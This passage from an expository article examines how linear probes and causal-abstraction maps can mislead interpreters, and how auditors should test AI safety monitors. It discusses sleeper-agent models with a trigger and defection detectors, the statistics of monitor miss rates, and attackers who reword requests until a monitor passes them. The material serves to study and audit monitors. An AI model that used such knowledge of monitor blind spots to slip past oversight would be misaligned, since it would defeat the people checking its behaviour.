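A successful patch can also mislead. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine a network with an extra neuron that records the gender of a sentence's subject but has no effect on anything later. Suppose this neuron is −2 in a sentence whose subject is "man" and +2 in one whose subject is "woman". A second coordinate makes the verb singular when it is negative and plural when it is positive. It equals −1 in both sentences, so their activations are (−2, −1) and (2, −1).

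A probe with the score x₁ + x₂ + 1 identifies gender perfectly. But patching along its direction, from the "woman" sentence into the "man" sentence, adds 2 to both coordinates and gives (0, 1). The network now continues "The man next to the counter" with "are". The researcher might conclude that the network uses gender to choose the verb, but the verb changed because the patch pushed the second coordinate across its threshold. Training the probe would be unlikely to give the second coordinate any weight if that coordinate never varied, but might do so if gender and number were correlated in the training texts.

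Sutter, Yao and colleagues produced this effect in a real model, Pythia-1b. They trained a linear map to make the subject's gender control whether the verb was singular or plural, and it worked across many layers, although gender doesn't affect verb number in English. They call the result a parasite feature because it joins a direction that separates the inputs to an unrelated direction that changes the output. They only speculate that steering with probes could fail in the same way, but the two-coordinate example shows that this is possible.

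One check is to swap the whole activation. In the example, this gives (2, −1) and the verb stays singular, so the change came from a combination of values that neither sentence produces by itself. Sutter, Yao and colleagues tested a genuine feature, subject number, and found that the activations for singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produced the matching verbs.

### Tracing what feeds a probe

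A different approach is to trace how the network computes the activation that the probe reads. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye et al., 2026) replaced a model's MLP layers with transcoders, which approximate each layer's output as a sum of a few sparse features. Researchers normally use transcoders to draw a graph of the features that led to the next token. The paper also drew a second graph, which shows the features that led to a linear probe's score.

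They then removed features that appeared in only one of the two graphs, or in both. Each cell gives the mean probe score after the removal, followed by how often the model's most likely next token changed.

| Features removed | Gemma-2-2B, toxicity | Gemma-2-2B, truthfulness | Llama-3.2-1B, truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 / 0% | 41.9 / 0% | 0.11 / 0% |
| Only in the probe's graph | 41.3 / 0% | 29.8 / 25% | 0.11 / 0% |
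| Only in the token's graph | 101.8 / 100% | 41.8 / 100% | 0.09 / 100% |
| In both graphs | 36.5 / 38% | 2.9 / 67% | 0.08 / 17% |

The model could lose most of the toxicity information that the probe detected and still output the same token. This makes sense when a prompt quotes a toxic message inside a harassment report, because the model may represent the toxicity and still continue with a harmless word such as "removed".

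Palit and colleagues conclude that the mechanisms that represent a concept are separable from those that produce the output. The table supports this for toxicity but much less for truthfulness. On Gemma, most of the truthfulness score depended on shared features, and on Llama, removing the probe's own features had no effect on the score. The method also picks features for their influence on a target, so removing them is expected to change that target. It is more informative that the other target often stays the same. However, the experiment measured effects only on the next token, and a toxicity signal could still affect what the model writes later.

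### The non-linear representation dilemma

Researchers also use interventions to test whether a network implements a whole algorithm, in a framework called causal abstraction. They propose an algorithm with named intermediate variables and look for an invertible map from activations to new coordinates, some of which stand for those variables. The test has four steps:

1. Run the network on two inputs, a base and a source, and apply the map to both activations.
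2. Replace the base's coordinates for one variable with the source's.
3. Convert the result back into an activation and let the network finish.
4. Compare its output with the algorithm's output after the same swap.

The share of matching outputs is called the interchange intervention accuracy. Researchers train the map to maximise this accuracy, so, as with a probe, it is unclear how much of the accuracy comes from the map rather than from the model.

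Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map can be any invertible function, it can match any algorithm for a task to any network, under five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation can produce each possible output.
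- The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The second condition means that an activation identifies its input, so the map can calculate the algorithm's variables from it. The third means that, after a swap, the inverse map can always find an activation that makes the network give the algorithm's answer. The map then performs all of the algorithm's computation. This creates the dilemma that a researcher who allows only linear maps may miss what the network represents nonlinearly, while one who allows every map can confirm any algorithm.

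The theorem shows only that such a map exists, so Sutter, Minder and colleagues also tried to train one. In one task, a language model has to complete a text such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records the order of the names. Nonlinear maps matched this algorithm almost perfectly to Pythia models with random weights, which can't do the task. This result goes beyond the theorem, because those models don't meet its last condition. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only on a fully trained model.

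In a second task, a small network received two pairs of vectors and had to decide whether the vectors were equal in both pairs or unequal in both. With linear maps, the network matched the expected algorithms much less closely at the third layer than at earlier ones, which seemed to show where it held its intermediate results. With nonlinear maps, the match was nearly perfect at every layer. But for an algorithm that only copied the first vector, accuracy stayed near 50% with every kind of map, so training does not always find the map that the theorem guarantees.

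One reply is to require the map to generalise. The nonlinear map's accuracy was low when the names in the test texts differed from those in training, so it had apparently learned something about particular names. Sutter, Minder and colleagues accept that generalisation should matter, and compare the map in their proof to extreme overfitting. This reply seems the most useful for a practitioner because anyone can run the test it requires. But it is incomplete, because their maps did generalise to new texts with familiar names, even on random networks.

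Another reply is to allow only linear maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues recommend this when there is reason to think the features are linear, but the work on parasite features shows that it is not always enough. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units to the tens. If Llama-3.1-8B does the same, replacing its "carry" with the one from 18 + 11, where there is nothing to carry, should change its answer from 91 to 81. Sutter, Yao and colleagues found a linear map that produced this kind of change using two dimensions of the activation. Yet removing those two dimensions lowered the model's accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing two random dimensions left it at 99.12% on average, with a spread of 0.13 points. The two dimensions found by the map therefore seem to contribute little to the model's addition, although the model might have compensated for their loss.

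A third reply comes from philosophy. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) relate the choice of maps to Putnam and Searle's argument that, under loose enough rules, almost any physical system implements almost any computation. They discuss three requirements for saying that part of a system represents a property: the part carries information about the property, the system uses that information, and the part can misrepresent the property. The last requirement counts against maps that fit everything. Suppose a network treats one pair of different shapes as the same. An algorithm with a special exception for that pair matches the network perfectly, but under that description the network has made no mistake. A simpler algorithm without the exception matches slightly less well, but it lets us say that the network misrepresented the shapes.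 Geiger and colleagues suggest that simpler descriptions may also predict better, but they offer no formula for how much accuracy to give up.

### Whether anyone can explain the monitor

Auditors may also want to know why a monitor flagged a particular text. Barez and colleagues observe that more complex probes are generally more accurate but harder to interpret. Even a linear probe, which has the simplest arithmetic, is hard to interpret because the individual coordinates of an activation rarely mean anything. A reviewer can't tell from "coordinate 1,203 added 0.4" why the monitor flagged the text. The weights are even less informative when coordinates are correlated. For example, if two coordinates are always equal, weights of 1 and 0 give the same scores as weights of 0 and 1.

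A polynomial probe adds up millions of products of activation coordinates, and each product usually contributes very little. An MLP probe whose hidden units set negative values to zero is linear for any one text, with exact weights that depend on which units are active. Another text may activate different units and so have different weights. In a probe with attention pooling, the evidence may not be at the most heavily weighted word, because that word's activation also reflects earlier text.

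A probe's direction may not represent what its builder intended, even when its origin is clear. Barez and colleagues describe a test by MacDiarmid and co-authors on "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when a trigger such as the year 2024 appears. The detector's direction came from the difference in activations between answering "yes" and "no" to questions such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" The detector identified the trigger with an AUROC above 0.99. But MacDiarmid and co-authors argued that activations with and without the trigger were so far apart that many directions would have separated them, so this result may not show that the model knew it was doing something dangerous.

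A reviewer can explain a score more usefully by making small changes to the text. They can make the request harmless while keeping the alarming words, or reword the request without changing its meaning, and see which change moves the score. This works equally well for linear, polynomial and MLP probes.

### What an audit report should state

An auditor can't judge a monitor from a single accuracy figure. The report should state at least the following.

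| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Probe family | The kind of probe, its training data and any penalty on its weights |
| Complexity | The number of weights or the rank, and how well the same probe learns control labels |
| Layer | The layers it reads, how the builder chose them, and the scores at other layers |
| Pooling | The method in training and in use, and the lengths of text in the test |
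| Thresholds | Their values, the data used to set them, and both error rates at those values |
| Baselines | Results for a text-only classifier, a prompted language model and an untrained network |
| Shifts tested | Each new kind of data, with its own error rates and number of cases |
| Model version | The exact weights, including any fine-tuning or quantisation, since an update can break a probe |

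Barez and colleagues also recommend reporting how much results vary across random seeds and data splits. They accept using probes to check activations for sensitive information, but not to evaluate whether a model is safe. An alarm from a monitor is a good reason to investigate, but the absence of one is reassuring only to the extent that tests show the monitor rarely misses cases it should flag.

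Suppose that a company claims its monitor misses fewer than 1% of attacks. If the true miss rate were 1%, the chance of catching all of n independent attacks would be 0.99ⁿ. To support the claim at 95% confidence, this chance must be at most 5%:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ log 0.05 / log 0.99 ≈ 298.1.

To support a limit of 1%, the auditor needs 299 attacks with no misses. For other limits, the number is roughly 3 divided by the limit, so 5% requires 59 attacks and 0.1% requires 2,995. If the monitor misses one attack, the auditor needs 473 in total to support the 1% limit. In the Gemini study, the MultiMax probe missed about one of 231 long attacks, which is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 2% at the same confidence.

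The attacks must also be independent. If a tester writes 30 attacks and rewords each one ten times, the monitor may catch or miss all ten versions together. In the worst case, the 300 texts give no more evidence than 30 would, and catching all of them supports an upper limit of only about 9.5% on the miss rate. The builder also has to fix the monitor and its threshold before the test. If she tries 20 monitors, each with a true miss rate of 1%, and tests each on 299 new attacks, about one of them will catch all 299 by luck.

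The calculation covers only attacks drawn the same way as those in the test. A clean result on 299 short English prompts doesn't show how well the monitor works on long documents, other languages or a new version of the model. It also doesn't cover attackers who keep rewording a request until the monitor lets it through, because they search for cases that a random sample seldom contains.
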